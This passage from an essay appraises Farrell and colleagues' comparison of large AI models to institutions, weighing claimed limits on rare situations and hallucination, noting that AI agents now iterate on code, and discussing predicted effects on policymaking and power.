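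The two more specific limits do not depend on the comparison with institutions, and the evidence for them is mixed. McCoy and colleagues derived the claim about rare situations from how models learn from text, and their cipher tests support it. The claim about hallucination is weaker, because leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, and the lack of a conception of truth in all of them would not explain that difference.

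The claim that existing systems are very far from acting on the world and learning from the results is out of date. AI agents now write programs, run them, read the errors and try again, sometimes over tasks that would take a person many hours. This does not show that they form goals of their own, which is also part of what Farrell and colleagues mean by agency. But "large model" no longer describes the whole system, much as "a set of rules" did not fully describe the offices Blau studied.

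The comparison is more useful for thinking about AI's effects than its limits. Farrell and colleagues write that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble that led to the 2008 crisis was building. They expect policymakers who rely on AI models to focus similarly on whatever the models make visible, and they expect power to shift towards the people who can make full use of the models. Both predictions could come true however capable the models become.
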